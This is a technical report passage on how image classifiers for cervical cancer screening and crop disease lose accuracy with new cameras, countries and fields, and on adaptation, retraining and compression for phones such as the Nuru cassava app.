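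The new model has three classes: normal, indeterminate and precancer or cancer. With only two classes, a tiny difference between photographs can move an equivocal case from "normal" to "precancer". A middle class makes such a complete reversal less likely. The network gives each class a probability, and the developers combine these into a severity score:

score = 0 × p(normal) + 1 × p(indeterminate) + 2 × p(precancer or cancer)

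For example, probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 give a score of 1.1 on a scale from 0 to 2.

The developers also used Monte Carlo dropout. Ordinary dropout switches off a random selection of the network's internal units at each training step, which stops the network from relying too heavily on a few of them. Developers normally turn it off after training, but with Monte Carlo dropout they leave it on, run the same photograph through the network many times and average the results. A small change in the photograph might reverse the answer in one run but is less likely to change the average much.

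The developers considered repeatability as well as accuracy when choosing between models. A repeatable model gives nearly the same score to two photographs of the same woman taken at the same visit. They measured this with 95% limits of agreement, which should contain about 95% of the differences between repeat scores. Narrower limits are better. In a preprint of the same study, Ahmed, Egemen and colleagues (2023) compared four versions on phone images after adding a small number of phone images to the training data.

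| Version | 95% limits of agreement |
|---|---|
| Two classes | 0.75 |
| Two classes with Monte Carlo dropout | 0.50 |
| Three classes | 0.51 |
| Three classes with Monte Carlo dropout | 0.41 |

A clinical test must be repeatable, but a repeatable test can still be wrong. A model that labels every woman "indeterminate" is perfectly repeatable. In one of the later retraining experiments, one version of the model never labeled one photograph of a woman "normal" and another of the same woman "precancer", yet it put 65.7% of women in the wrong class, close to the error rate of about 67% expected from random guessing among three classes.

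### Separating the camera from the country

Ahmed and colleagues externally validated the model on 1,669 images of 580 women from Bolivia, Brazil, Cameroon, El Salvador, Kenya and Thailand. Staff in all six countries used the same phone model, a Samsung Galaxy J8. The researchers ran three tests. "Extreme errors" are precancers labelled normal, or normal cases labelled precancer.

| Training data | Test data | AUC, normal against the rest | AUC, precancer against the rest | Extreme errors |
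|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original cameras | Original cameras | 0.88 | 0.82 | 3.7% |
| Original cameras | J8, six countries | 0.65 | 0.60 | No "normal" answers |
| Original cameras and J8 from five countries | J8, Bolivia | 0.70 | 0.79 | 9.1% |

Without retraining, the model never labelled a J8 image "normal", so it could not have cleared any healthy women. Retraining with J8 images from other countries improved the results in Bolivia. The network's internal features also grouped the images by camera, while images from different countries overlapped. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that a new device requires retraining but a new country does not, provided that the training data include the device.

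The countries and the selection of patients changed along with the camera, so the first comparison does not isolate the camera's effect. In Cameroon, Kenya and Thailand, the women had already tested positive on VIA. Even those without precancer probably had white patches, which made them harder to classify.

The evidence on how the model performs in a new country is weaker still. The AUC for identifying normal images in Bolivia was 0.70, only slightly above the 0.65 that Ahmed and colleagues call a failure. The AUC for precancer was better, but only 15 of the 88 Bolivian women had precancer, so its rough 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.65 to 0.93. That range is compatible with either almost no loss of performance in a new country or a large one.

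### How many women a new phone requires

The researchers then added J8 images to the training data in stages and tested each version on J8 images from 230 other women. For every woman with precancer, they added two normal and two indeterminate cases to match the balance in the original training data. The table shows some of the stages.

| Women with precancer added | Total women added | Wrong class | Extreme errors |
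|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 65 | 65.7% | 7.8% |
| 26 | 130 | 46.1% | 4.8% |
| 45 | 225 | 44.8% | 7.0% |
| 60 | 300 | 33.9% | 6.5% |
| 70 | 350 | 27.8% | 6.0% |

The largest addition was 1,025 images of 350 women. By then the AUC had levelled off at around 0.9, and the model still worked well on the original cameras. Most of the improvement came from fewer errors that were off by one class, such as labelling a precancer "indeterminate". The number of extreme errors, which are the most dangerous, hardly changed.

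The AUC of 0.9 may also overstate how much the model learned about disease. All 154 women from Brazil were in the precancer class, compared with 2 of the 100 from Cameroon, and Kenya contributed no normal cases. Ranking the 580 women only by the share of precancer cases among the women from their country gives an AUC of 0.92. The retrained models had been trained on images from the same countries as the test women, so they could have used differences between clinics as a shortcut, as the pneumonia model in the first section did.

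The network's features overlap between countries, which is some evidence against this explanation, but that overlap was seen in the model before retraining. In the Bolivian test, where the model had not been trained on local images, the AUC for precancer was only 0.79. A better retraining study would include all three classes from every country and test on countries left out of training.

Collecting the images is expensive because precancer is rare. At a prevalence of 1%, a programme would have to examine about 7,000 women to find 70 with precancer. If it examined only women with HPV, at a prevalence of 5%, it would need about 1,400. Each apparent case also requires a biopsy and a pathologist, which are scarce in the places the classifier is meant to serve.

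### Two phones in the same Zambian programme

The study by Hu and colleagues better isolates the effect of the camera, because the manufacturer, country and screening programme stayed the same. It recruited 8,204 women at eight public health facilities in Zambia between 2019 and 2021, and nurses photographed the cervix with a Samsung Galaxy J8 or a Galaxy A21s.

A model trained on A21s images had an AUC of 0.91 on that phone and 0.79 on the J8. A model trained on J8 images had an AUC of 0.83 on the A21s. The two models may have had different amounts of training data, but these are still large drops in AUC for a switch between two cheap phones from the same company.

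Adding images from the old phone, the J8, reduced the number needed from the new one, the A21s. Training on 790 A21s images alone gave an AUC of 0.87 on that phone. Training on 197 A21s images and 1,041 J8 images gave the same AUC with 75% fewer images from the new phone. At the usual three photographs per woman, that means photographing about 66 women instead of 263. The AUC of 0.91 came from the full A21s dataset of 13,484 images, about two-thirds of which were set aside for training.

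The final A21s model had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 86% for CIN2+, after adjustment to represent general screening. That sensitivity is well above WHO's average for VIA, but it is probably an overestimate. Nurses took biopsies only from women with visible lesions, so women whose precancer they overlooked were counted as healthy. Suppose 100 women have precancer and the nurses see lesions in 80. If the model detects 68 of those 80 and 5 of the other 20, its true sensitivity is 73%, but its measured sensitivity would be 85%. Hu and colleagues say that an unpublished follow-up study, which referred all women with HPV for biopsy, found lower sensitivity.

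The team also removed out-of-focus images by hand before the test. Even with the remaining images, the two-class model's answer depended on which photograph the nurse used in 12% of women with at least two photographs.

### One device in nine countries

The HPV-Automated Visual Evaluation (PAVE) study combines the three-class classifier with an HPV test. Women collect their own vaginal samples, and the test sorts infections into four groups by cancer risk. Women with HPV then have a photograph and a biopsy. *Initial evaluation of a new cervical screening strategy* gives the first results, from 1,832 women with HPV at sites in nine countries. Befano, Kalpathy-Cramer and colleagues (2025) found that the HPV group and the classifier's result each helped predict CIN3 or worse after accounting for the other.

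By April 2025, PAVE had enrolled 50,450 women. *Novel screening and triage approach to detect cervical precancer* (de Sanjosé and the PAVE Consortium, 2026) analysed 7,535 who had HPV and complete data. Staff photographed the cervix with a single device, the IRIS mobile colposcope, which magnifies and lights it. CIN3 or worse was found in 5.9% of women without known HIV and 12.2% of women with HIV. The risk was 1.8% in women with the lowest-risk HPV types and a "normal" image, and 42.6% in women with HIV, the most dangerous HPV type and a "severe" image.

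A clinic could use this wide range of risks to decide whom to treat first. But the two extremes differ in HPV type and HIV status as well as in the classifier's result, so the range does not measure how much the photograph added. The results also pool nine countries, so the classifier could work badly in one of them even if the average is good. The study's HPV rates imply that at least 13,600 enrolled women had HPV, and the analysis seems to cover little more than half of them. If women with missing data had different risks, the estimates could be wrong.

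### Colposcopy images from four countries

In *Towards Global AI-Driven Cervical Cancer Screening*, Tran, Sümer and colleagues (2026) developed a model on 870 colposcopy images, about three-quarters from Germany and the rest from India. During training they randomly changed colours, added noise and covered parts of the images to make the model less sensitive to the camera. Its results for CIN2+, given in the table, show how much performance can still vary when the camera is not fixed.

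| Test country | Images | AUC (95% confidence interval) | Specificity at 90% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 177 | 0.74 (0.66–0.81) | 28% |
| India | 197 | 0.80 (0.71–0.88) | 38% |
| Cambodia | 165 | 0.60 (0.51–0.74) | 28% |
| Romania | 100 | 0.54 (0.41–0.65) | 20% |

The model did best in the two countries represented in its training data, although the Indian test images came from a different hospital. In Cambodia and Romania, it was not much better than guessing. Cameras, patients and disease rates differed between the datasets, so the results can't show whether the device or the country matters more. Still, they make it risky to assume, without a local test, that a model will work in a new country.

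Tran and colleagues report that the random changes to images and related techniques raised the AUC on the combined test data, where the final model reached 0.76. But 63% of the German women had CIN2+, compared with 20% to 37% elsewhere. Ranking the images by country alone would give a combined AUC of about 0.70, so results for each country are a better guide to how well the model detects disease.

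### A locked phone in Bangladesh and Uganda

Photographs can still be poor when the model always runs on the same type of device. Koot, Kabukye and colleagues (2026), in *Applying an AI Decision Support Device During Cervical Cancer Screening*, studied a classifier on a modified Motorola phone in rural Bangladesh and Uganda. The classifier worked offline, and the developers had disabled the phone's SIM card and Wi-Fi to protect privacy. Midwives used it while examining 1,183 women with HPV.

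The classifier was 98% accurate in laboratory tests but did less well in the field. Its developers had trained it on only 102 images, which a single expert had labelled by eye, so it could learn that expert's mistakes. Biopsy results would have been a more reliable standard.

Midwives liked the phone's light and simple instructions, but found it hard to hold the phone steady, zoom in and perform the examination at the same time. The developers tried attaching the phone to the speculum, the instrument that holds the vagina open, but this made the speculum too heavy, so an assistant held the phone instead. Specialists reviewed 285 pictures and rejected 38 (13%) for poor quality. Even without the classifier, supervisors could use the usable pictures to give a second opinion remotely.

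### One approved device or training for many

Approving a single device removes a large source of acquisition shift and lets a programme use its scarce biopsies to validate one combination of camera and model. PAVE takes this approach, as does *Bringing Cervical Cancer Screening Closer to Women* (Shamsunder, Digumarti and colleagues, 2026), an Indian study that used one dedicated device, the Smart Scope CX, for readings by nurses, remote experts and AI.

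The main risk is that the manufacturer will raise the price or stop making the device, as happened with the cerviscope. Ordinary phones are cheaper, but Hu and colleagues point out that each phone model has a short life. A software update could also change how a phone processes images, even if the camera stays the same.

Training on many devices would reduce this dependence. The Zambian results suggest that data from one phone can partly replace data from another, but they cover only two phones from one manufacturer. Nobody has yet shown how many devices a cervical screening model must be trained on before it can work on an unfamiliar one without retraining.

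For now, a programme has more reason to require a single device than to let clinics use whatever phones they have. It should still prepare for a replacement by photographing some women with both the old and new devices before the old one becomes unavailable. Each woman's biopsy result would then label both sets of her images. Even without biopsies, comparing the scores for each pair of images would show how far the new camera shifted them.

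## Crop disease photographs: from the laboratory to the field

A crop advice service has to accept photographs from whatever phone a farmer owns, in any light and against any background, whereas a cervical screening programme can require a single camera. Many published leaf classifiers were trained on pictures taken under much more controlled conditions, and their accuracy often falls sharply outside the laboratory. Adding a few labelled photographs from a new field restores much of the lost accuracy there, but the studies that measured this gain did not test whether it carried over to another farm.

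### PlantVillage and the 2016 result

The best-known laboratory collection is PlantVillage, which has about 54,000 photographs taken against plain backgrounds. Each photograph shows a single leaf, face up, from one of 14 crops. The 38 classes each combine a crop with a disease or with "healthy". Noyan's classifier predicted many of these labels correctly from background pixels alone.

Mohanty, Hughes and Salathé (2016), in *Using Deep Learning for Image-Based Plant Disease Detection*, trained convolutional networks on this collection, and the best one correctly classified 99.35% of held-out images. Many leaves appear in several photographs, so as a precaution the researchers kept photographs they knew showed the same leaf on the same side of the split. Removing the backgrounds lowered the best F1 score only from 0.9934 to 0.9925, and a network trained on a fifth of the images still reached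 98.2%.

All of these checks used PlantVillage images. On two sets of 121 and 119 photographs from web searches and agricultural advice sites, accuracy fell to 31.4% and 31.7%. Random guessing would give 2.6%, so the networks had learned something about disease. But with so few images, each figure is uncertain by about 8 percentage points either way, and each came from whichever network did best on that set. Specifying the crop, as a farmer could, raised accuracy on the first set to 47.8% for crops with at least two classes, where guessing would give 22.5%.

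Mohanty and colleagues expected that larger and more varied datasets would be enough to raise accuracy substantially. Later experiments support the need for variety but offer weaker evidence that quantity alone helps.

### What changes in the field

A photograph from a farm usually includes soil, weeds or other leaves. Sun and shade change the colours, and the leaf may be curled, wet or half hidden. These are mostly acquisition shifts, and some destroy information. Networks often shrink an image to about 224 pixels across. A spot one-twentieth as wide as the leaf is about 11 pixels wide if the leaf fills the picture, but only about 2 if it takes up a fifth of the width.

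Plants in the field also differ from those in laboratory photographs. Early symptoms are small, some diseases appear first on the underside of the leaf or on the stem, and a leaf may have two diseases when the classifier can predict only one. *Multimodal Deep Learning and Foundation Models for Early Detection and Forecasting* notes that crop variety, climate and pathogen populations also vary between regions and seasons. A variety that reacts to infection with yellowing instead of brown spots may not resemble any image in the training set.

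Disease prevalence usually differs between training images and the field as well. *Rethinking Plant Disease Diagnosis* (Benabbas, Brahimi and colleagues, 2025) uses PlantVillage potato images for training, with 2,000 diseased leaves and 152 healthy ones. That is a far higher share of disease than in most fields.

### Training on laboratory images, field images or both

In *AgriPath*, Mooraj, Pantazopoulos and Suglia (2026) combined public collections into a set of 111,307 images and marked each one as laboratory or field. They then drew a more balanced set of about 28,000 images in 65 classes and trained the same networks on different parts of it. The table gives macro F1 scores (0 to 100) for two convolutional networks.

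| Training images | Network | Laboratory test | Field test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory only | ResNet-50 | 96.7 | 4.3 |
| Laboratory only | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 97.5 | 6.3 |
| Field only | ResNet-50 | 13.4 | 73.2 |
| Field only | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 12.8 | 78.8 |
| Both | ResNet-50 | 97.2 | 69.9 |
| Both | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 97.1 | 74.6 |

Field scores below 7 exaggerate the effect of the change in photography, because some classes have images from only one setting. For example, the laboratory sources cover four rice conditions, while one of the field sources covers ten. A network cannot identify a disease missing from its training data, so it scores zero on those classes however well it handles soil and sunlight in the photographs.

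The scores of 70 to 75 after mixed training have the opposite weakness. Mooraj and colleagues split the images at random within each class, so the field test used photographs from the same collections as the training set. Both networks also did slightly better on the field test when trained without laboratory images.

A second experiment measures the gap more fairly. In *Multi-Crop Leaf Disease Recognition*, Nalwanga, Bunda and colleagues (2026) trained a network on PlantVillage and tested it on PlantDoc, a smaller collection of cluttered photographs whose 13 crops all appear in PlantVillage. The network's F1 score for disease fell from 99.1 to 12.9. Its F1 score for naming the crop was only 24.1, so missing disease classes cannot explain the failure.

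Nalwanga and colleagues then trained a network on 167,427 images from six collections from the United States, India, Ghana, Uganda and Tanzania, and the score on PlantDoc rose to 39.6. The pool included PlantDoc's training images, so this did not test the network on an unseen source. A network trained on those images alone scored 58.1. PlantDoc made up only 1.5% of the pool, and the pooled network had more classes to choose from, so the extra images may have reduced the influence of the relevant ones.

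Published results for systems trained on PlantVillage and tested on PlantDoc vary widely. *GreenAid*, a paper on a plant disease app, lists accuracies of 48%, 60% and 68% for other systems. Accuracy gives more weight to common classes than macro F1 does, and studies may choose different classes or crop the photographs differently. A buyer should therefore ask how a developer ran the test, even when the dataset names are familiar.

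### Moving from one field to another

Models trained on outdoor photographs also lose accuracy at new sites, so plain backgrounds are only part of the problem. Cánovas-Rodríguez, González-Illán and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Domain Shift in Peach Leaf Damage Classification*, trained 14 networks on 1,366 peach leaves from public photographs, many taken with smartphones in varied outdoor light. They tested the networks on leaves from a commercial orchard in Murcia, Spain. Twelve of the 14 did worse there, and the average macro F1 score fell from 0.79 to 0.58.

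The network with the best macro F1 score on public images (0.849) scored only 0.548 in the orchard, while another scored about 0.81 on both. The orchard ranking is uncertain, though, because the test used only about 37 leaves. The whole orchard set had seven leaves with insect damage, so one or two leaves in the test determined a quarter of the score. The public and orchard scores also average over different classes, six for the public images and four for the orchard.

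Paul (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Bangladeshi Rice Leaf Disease Classifiers*, trained three types of network on each of three collections of photographs and tested them on the other two. The average macro F1 score was 0.719 within a collection and 0.436 across collections. The tests across collections used only the classes that both collections shared, which was two classes for four of the six pairs and three for the other two. Random guessing would score about 0.5 with two equally common classes and 0.33 with three, or 0.44 on average. The networks therefore did no better than guessing on a new collection, even though all three collections came from Bangladesh.

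In the largest of these studies, *Robust Plant Disease Diagnosis with Few Target-Domain Samples*, Nogami, Kagiwada and Iyatomi (2025) used 223,073 photographs of cucumber, tomato and aubergine leaves from 23 fields. They trained on some fields and tested on others, except for a few diseases where they could only separate the seasons. With more than 186,000 training images, the average F1 score was 47.7 for cucumber, 61.5 for tomato and 75.5 for aubergine. The score for bacterial spot on cucumber was 1.7, despite 4,362 training photographs. Having many images evidently does not make up for drawing them from only a few fields.

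### Why a random split inflates accuracy

Nogami and colleagues cite an earlier study that measured this inflation directly, using more than 220,000 leaf images. F1 scores ranged from 98.2 to 99.5 when the training and test images came from the same field, and from 49.6 to 87.6 when they came from different fields.

One cause is near-duplicates. Suppose a researcher takes three photographs of every plant and puts a random 20% of the photographs in the test set. The chance that a test photograph's two companions are also in the test set is about 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. About 96% of test photographs therefore have a near-copy in the training set, so a network can score well by memorizing individual plants.

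Keeping each plant's photographs on one side of the train-test split prevents duplicates across it, but images taken in one field on one afternoon still share the same soil, light, phone and crop variety. If each disease also has its own plot, a model can predict the disease from these features. *Fusing Perceptual Vision Experts with Multimodal LLMs for Explainable Plant Disease Diagnosis* (2026) describes such a dataset, in which researchers labelled images partly by the plot they came from and then split them at random. The paper states that its results do not establish performance on new plants, rows or sessions.

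Photographs from experimental plots have reliable labels when researchers infect the plants themselves. *Hierarchical Object Detection and Recognition Framework for Practical Plant Disease Diagnosis* (2024) used 281,678 images from 27 Japanese experiment stations that grew and inoculated plants under strict disease control. The study tested at different locations from those used for training, so recognising the plot would not improve a network's score. But strict control also excludes the mixed infections that a farmer may photograph.

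### Altering the training images

Augmentation means randomly altering the training images while keeping their labels, as Tran and colleagues did with colposcopy images. If the same diseased leaf appears in many tints, colour cast becomes a less useful clue and the network has to rely more on the shape and texture of the lesion. Augmentation can be done without any data from the new field.

In Paul's rice experiment, stronger augmentation raised the average F1 score across collections from 0.436 to 0.506, with gains in 15 of 18 comparisons. One comparison improved by 0.41, and without it the average gain would be about 0.05 instead of 0.07. Paul lists the same kinds of alteration for ordinary and stronger augmentation, so it is unclear what another developer should copy. The networks had never seen the collections on which they improved, but an average of 0.506 is still close to guessing.

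Removing the background had a similar average effect. Paul used segmentation software to black out everything except the leaf, and the F1 score rose by 0.066. The gain was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.062), and a simpler segmentation method gave a gain of 0.040. Nogami and colleagues report that background removal helped little in the earlier study of 220,000 images. Masking the background does not correct for differences in light, camera and crop variety, which also affect the pixels of the leaf itself.

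Developers can also generate artificial training images, such as a healthy leaf with disease symptoms painted on. Nogami and colleagues point out that a generator trained only on images from the original fields produces images of limited variety, so it cannot reproduce the conditions of a very different field.

### Aligning the features of two fields

Adversarial alignment uses unlabelled photographs from the new field. The network turns each image into a list of numbers, called features, and a classifier names the disease from them. A second classifier learns to tell from the same features whether the image came from the old field or the new one. Training adjusts the features to minimise

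disease error − λ × field error,

where λ sets the weight of the second term. The features should end up useful for naming diseases but useless for telling the fields apart.

Aligning the features of training and field images can backfire if disease is rarer in the new field. Suppose half the training leaves are diseased, but only 5% of those in the new field are. If alignment gives the features the same distribution in both sets, the classifier will flag the same share of leaves as diseased in each. A classifier that is perfect on the training images would then flag 50% of the leaves in the new field, and at least 45% of its predictions there would be wrong.

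Nogami and colleagues mention some successes with leaf diseases, but say that alignment works less well when the fields differ greatly and typically needs many unlabelled images. *On the Transferability of Agricultural Weed Detection Under Cross-Field Distribution Shift* (2026) tested a modern adaptation method on a related task, moving weed detectors between fields. It found no consistent improvement, even with the help of a validation set from the new field to choose which version of each detector to keep.

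In *Quantifying the reliability gap in cross-domain plant disease classification*, Xiang, Shi and Zhu (2026) tested several other standard techniques on the shift from PlantVillage to PlantDoc, including simple adaptation to the target images and letting the network withhold doubtful answers. They report that these techniques had limited efficacy.

### Recomputing the normalisation statistics

Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which put each feature on a standard scale by converting its value a to (a − μ) / σ, where μ and σ are the feature's mean and standard deviation in the training data. Adaptive batch normalisation replaces μ and σ with the mean and standard deviation in photographs from the new field. It needs no labels and almost no computation. If every photograph from a new phone is slightly darker, the new values can cancel the difference.

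The method has the same weakness as alignment when the mix of diseases changes. Suppose a feature equals 1 for diseased leaves and 0 for healthy ones. If half the training leaves are diseased, the feature's mean (μ) and standard deviation (σ) are both 0.5, so healthy leaves come out at −1 and diseased leaves at +1, with a natural cut-off at 0. In a field where 10% of leaves are diseased, μ is 0.1 and σ is 0.3. Healthy leaves now come out at −0.33, much closer to the cut-off, so a shadow or a speck of dirt can more easily make the model label a healthy leaf as diseased.

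In the rice experiment, this adjustment lowered the average F1 score by 0.119 for one network and 0.060 for another, and left the third almost unchanged (+0.013). Scores tended to fall more when the mix of classes differed more between the two collections, which fits the explanation above. Paul also suggests that deeper networks are affected more because they have more of these layers, but three networks are too few to establish that.

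### Ten labelled photographs per disease

The largest measured gains came from labelled photographs taken in the new fields. Nogami and colleagues added ten per class, 300 in total, and tested several ways of using them. The table gives the average F1 score for each crop on the remaining photographs from those fields.

| Training method | Cucumber | Tomato | Aubergine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original fields only | 47.7 | 61.5 | 75.5 |
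| New images mixed with the old | 64.9 | 72.1 | 81.9 |
| Fine-tuning on the new images | 68.4 | 77.1 | 84.5 |
| Metric learning that favours the new images | 77.2 | 78.3 | 85.2 |

Simple mixing probably helped least because the new images made up only about 0.16% of the total. Fine-tuning avoids this problem because its second stage uses the new images alone.

Metric learning trains the network to give images of the same disease similar features. At each step it compares an image x with one example xᵢ from each class, and converts the distances between their features f into probabilities:

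P(class i) = exp(−‖f(x) − f(xᵢ)‖²) / Σⱼ exp(−‖f(x) − f(xⱼ)‖²)

Nogami and colleagues drew about 70% of training examples from the new field so that its few images had a strong influence. They apparently chose 70% because it gave the best test scores, which could account for their method's narrow lead on tomato and aubergine over fine-tuning. Its lead of almost 9 points on cucumber is more convincing.

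Fine-tuning on about 143 orchard leaves also produced large gains in the peach study. The best network's macro F1 score rose from 0.56 to 0.93, though this meant classifying 35 of the 37 test leaves correctly instead of 30. Cánovas-Rodríguez and colleagues reported each network's result under whichever fine-tuning method worked best for it, and even then three of the 14 networks got worse.

The two studies got different results from retraining only the end of the network. Nogami and colleagues fine-tuned only the final layer and gained 9 to 21 points. In the peach study, retraining only the final classification layers improved no network by more than about 0.02 and made many of them much worse. This may be because the first team's network had already been trained on 186,000 field photographs, so its features suited the task, while the peach networks had been trained on only 1,366 leaves.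 A developer with a small original dataset should probably retrain more of the network.

In both studies, the test photographs came from the same fields as the new training photographs. This is a smaller version of the random-split problem, and some of the gain may come from the models learning the soil and light of those fields.

### Models that match images to words

Vision-language models learn from images paired with text. CLIP, released by OpenAI in 2021, converts images and sentences into features that can be compared directly. A user writes a description of each disease, and the model picks the description whose features are closest to those of the photograph, so it needs no labelled photographs of leaves.

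Benabbas and colleagues tested image models on 945 potato photographs from a farming app, collections made in Africa and Peru, and the internet. CLIP had a macro F1 score of 66.3 for telling early blight, late blight and healthy leaves apart. Convolutional networks trained on PlantVillage scored 30 to 34, about the same as guessing. However, CLIP's training images came from the web and may have included some of the 281 test photographs from the internet.

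A vision transformer network trained on the same PlantVillage images scored 61.4. Its AUC was higher than CLIP's (0.87 to 0.89, against 0.80), so it ranked the photographs better, but its thresholds between classes were less accurate. A few local photographs might be enough to correct them, much as tuberculosis programmes reset their thresholds.

A larger version of CLIP did far worse in the AgriPath experiment, scoring 14.3 without training. That experiment had 65 classes instead of three, and its prompts only named each disease, while those used by Benabbas and colleagues described the symptoms.

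Mooraj and colleagues also fine-tuned models that write their answers as text. After training on laboratory images alone, the best of these, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, scored 24.6 in the field, compared with 4.3 and 6.3 for the convolutional networks. With mixed training, its lead over the better convolutional network shrank to about 4 points (78.4 against 74.6). Qwen2.5-VL-7B has roughly 300 times as many parameters as that network, which makes it much harder to run on a cheap phone. The text-writing models also sometimes invented diseases or returned blank answers. Much stronger models have appeared since, so these scores are a poor guide to what the best current ones could do.

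### When nobody has photographed the field

Augmentation, background removal and vision-language models can help in a new field because they use no images from it, but in tests either the gains were small or performance remained poor. Fine-tuning produced better results, but only for fields that had supplied labelled photographs. To test directly whether its benefits spread to other fields, researchers could fine-tune a model on ten photographs per disease from one new field, then measure its performance in a second new field.

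Fine-tuning is already practical for a research station or a cooperative with a fixed set of plots. In the study by Nogami and colleagues, ten photographs per class came to between 70 and 120 for each crop, which an expert could label in a day or two. An app for thousands of smallholdings, such as Nuru for cassava, cannot collect a set of photographs from every farm. Its developers would do better to label photographs from many farms, varieties and seasons than to take more photographs on a few farms.

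Local photographs also cannot show a disease that has not yet arrived. The Spanish orchard had no bacterial spot or mite damage when the researchers visited, so they fine-tuned their networks on the other four classes. If bacterial spot appeared the following year, early detection would be especially valuable, but the adapted model would have had no local examples to learn from.

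## A phone app that works offline: Nuru and cassava disease

PlantVillage Nuru is a free phone app that diagnoses diseases of cassava, a root crop, without an internet connection. Working offline avoids the upload delays that slowed eye screening in Thai clinics. But the model has to be small enough to run on a cheap phone, and its developers may never hear about its mistakes. In its main evaluation, Nuru recognised symptoms better than agricultural extension officers, who advise farmers. Its accuracy depended heavily on the disease, the severity of the symptoms and the version of the app.

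### Two viruses and a mite

Africa grows more than half of the world's cassava. Two viral diseases there cause losses of over US$1 billion a year, according to Scientific American's *Protecting Cassava from Disease?*. Cassava mosaic disease causes pale patches on the leaves and, in severe cases, distorts them. Brown streak disease is harder to recognise because its leaf symptoms are faint and usually appear low on the plant, and a farmer can't see the root rot it causes without digging up the plant. Green mites, a pest, do most of their visible damage to the upper leaves.

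Farmers grow cassava from stem cuttings, so a missed infection can spread into the next crop. They limit the two viruses by planting resistant varieties, pulling out infected plants early and taking cuttings only from healthy ones. A false alarm can lead them to pull out a healthy plant. Few farmers can ask an expert. PotatoPro's *Smartphone app Nuru helps farmers control potato and sweetpotato diseases* (2022) reports that African countries have between 1,000 and 10,000 farmers for each extension officer.

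Penn State University and the International Institute of Tropical Agriculture (IITA), among others, developed Nuru and launched it in 2018. The user points the phone at an unhealthy-looking leaf, and the app draws boxes around the leaflets and names the condition in each. After the user checks several leaves, the app diagnoses the whole plant and gives advice on what to do. The developers trained the cassava model on 2,756 photographs from fields on the Tanzanian coast, not on the PlantVillage laboratory collection.

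### Fitting a network onto a phone

*A Mobile-Based Deep Learning Model for Cassava Disease Diagnosis* (Ramcharan, McCloskey and colleagues, 2019) describes an early version of the cassava model. It uses MobileNet, a network designed for phones, and shrinks each camera frame to 300 × 300 pixels. A Samsung Galaxy S5 took 50 to 200 milliseconds to process a frame.

MobileNet saves space by splitting each convolution, the step in which small filters scan the image for patterns, into two parts. Suppose a layer uses 3 × 3 filters to turn 128 channels (grids of numbers) into 256. An ordinary layer needs 3 × 3 × 128 × 256 = 294,912 weights. MobileNet first applies one 3 × 3 filter to each channel, then mixes the channels at each point. This needs 3 × 3 × 128 + 128 × 256 = 33,920 weights, about a ninth as many.

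Developers can shrink the file further by storing each weight less precisely, which is called quantisation. A weight normally takes 32 bits. *Mobile-Friendly Deep Learning for Plant Disease Detection* (Kumar, Monga and colleagues, 2025) compares six phone networks that take up about 12 to 32 megabytes at that precision. Using 8 bits per weight would cut this to about 3 to 8 megabytes.

With 8 bits, each weight must become one of 256 whole numbers, from 0 to 255. Shen, Edalati and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness to distribution shifts of compressed networks for edge devices*, give the usual formula:

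q = round(w / s + z)

Here w is the original weight, s is the step size and z is the whole number that stands for zero. Suppose the weights in a layer run from −1.00 to 1.55. The step is 2.55 / 255 = 0.01, and z is 100. A weight of 0.4237 becomes round(42.37 + 100) = 142. The phone converts this back to 0.01 × (142 − 100) = 0.42, with an error of 0.0037. With 4 bits there are only 16 whole numbers, so the step is 0.17 and z is 6. The same weight becomes 8, which converts back to 0.34, with an error of 0.0837.

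Phones have other limits besides memory. *Automated Plant Disease and Pest Detection System Using Hybrid Lightweight CNN-MobileViT Models* (2025), which describes an offline app for the Tigray region of Ethiopia, notes that farmers there typically have cheap Android phones with slow processors and limited battery life. Continuous video analysis also heats the phone, which then slows its processor to prevent damage.

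Surveying 100 plants, at six leaves per plant and 10 seconds per leaf, would keep the camera and processor running for 100 minutes. If they draw 3 watts, they would use roughly 5 watt-hours, or more than 40% of a typical 11.5 watt-hour battery. Analysing one still photograph per leaf would cut the processing time to about two minutes. It might also improve accuracy, since the model did slightly better on still images than on video when Ramcharan and colleagues tested both.

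### Does a smaller model lose more on unfamiliar images?

Shrinking a model can make it less accurate on unfamiliar images even if its accuracy on ordinary test images hardly changes. Rounding the model's numbers to shrink it slightly alters its score for each answer, which matters only when the top two scores are close. If the model scores "mosaic disease" at 4.0 and "healthy" at 1.0, an error of 0.1 is harmless. On an unfamiliar photograph the scores might be 2.05 and 2.00, and the same error could reverse the answer.

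Shen and colleagues tested several ways of shrinking a network, including pruning, which removes the parts of a trained network that seem least important, and distillation, which trains a small network to imitate a larger one. They used pictures of 31 kinds of office object, such as backpacks and bookcases, from Amazon's website, a webcam and a high-quality camera. They trained each network on one source and tested it on the other two. The table gives average accuracy.

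| Network | Parameters (millions) | Same source | New sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 58.2 | 91.3% | 78.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.6 | 92.6% | 76.6% |
| ResNet-18 | 11.2 | 91.0% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-18, distilled from ResNet-50 | 11.2 | 93.2% | 68.6% |
| ResNet-50, pruned | 11.2 | 89.3% | 61.8% |
| ResNet-50, pruned further | 4.5 | 80.2% | 25.2% |

The largest and smallest unpruned networks were almost equally accurate on familiar pictures, but the largest was 10 points more accurate on pictures from new sources. Pruning ResNet-50 to about half its size lowered its accuracy by 3 points on familiar pictures and 15 on new ones. Rounding to 8 bits did much less damage, lowering accuracy across five networks trained on the Amazon pictures by an average of 1.5 points on familiar pictures and 1.2 on new ones, so the loss was no greater under shift.

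Rounding to 4 bits is riskier. In *Recti-Q*, Yaghoubi Araghi, Pilevar and Lin (2026) found that one network lost 0.9 points on ordinary photographs after this rounding, but 5.6 points on photographs with altered contrast. They reported the worst cases, so the typical extra loss is probably smaller. *PlantVLM-Edge* (2026) found that 8-bit rounding had almost no effect on crop-health models that answer questions about images, while simple 4-bit rounding did more harm on the dataset with more varied questions.

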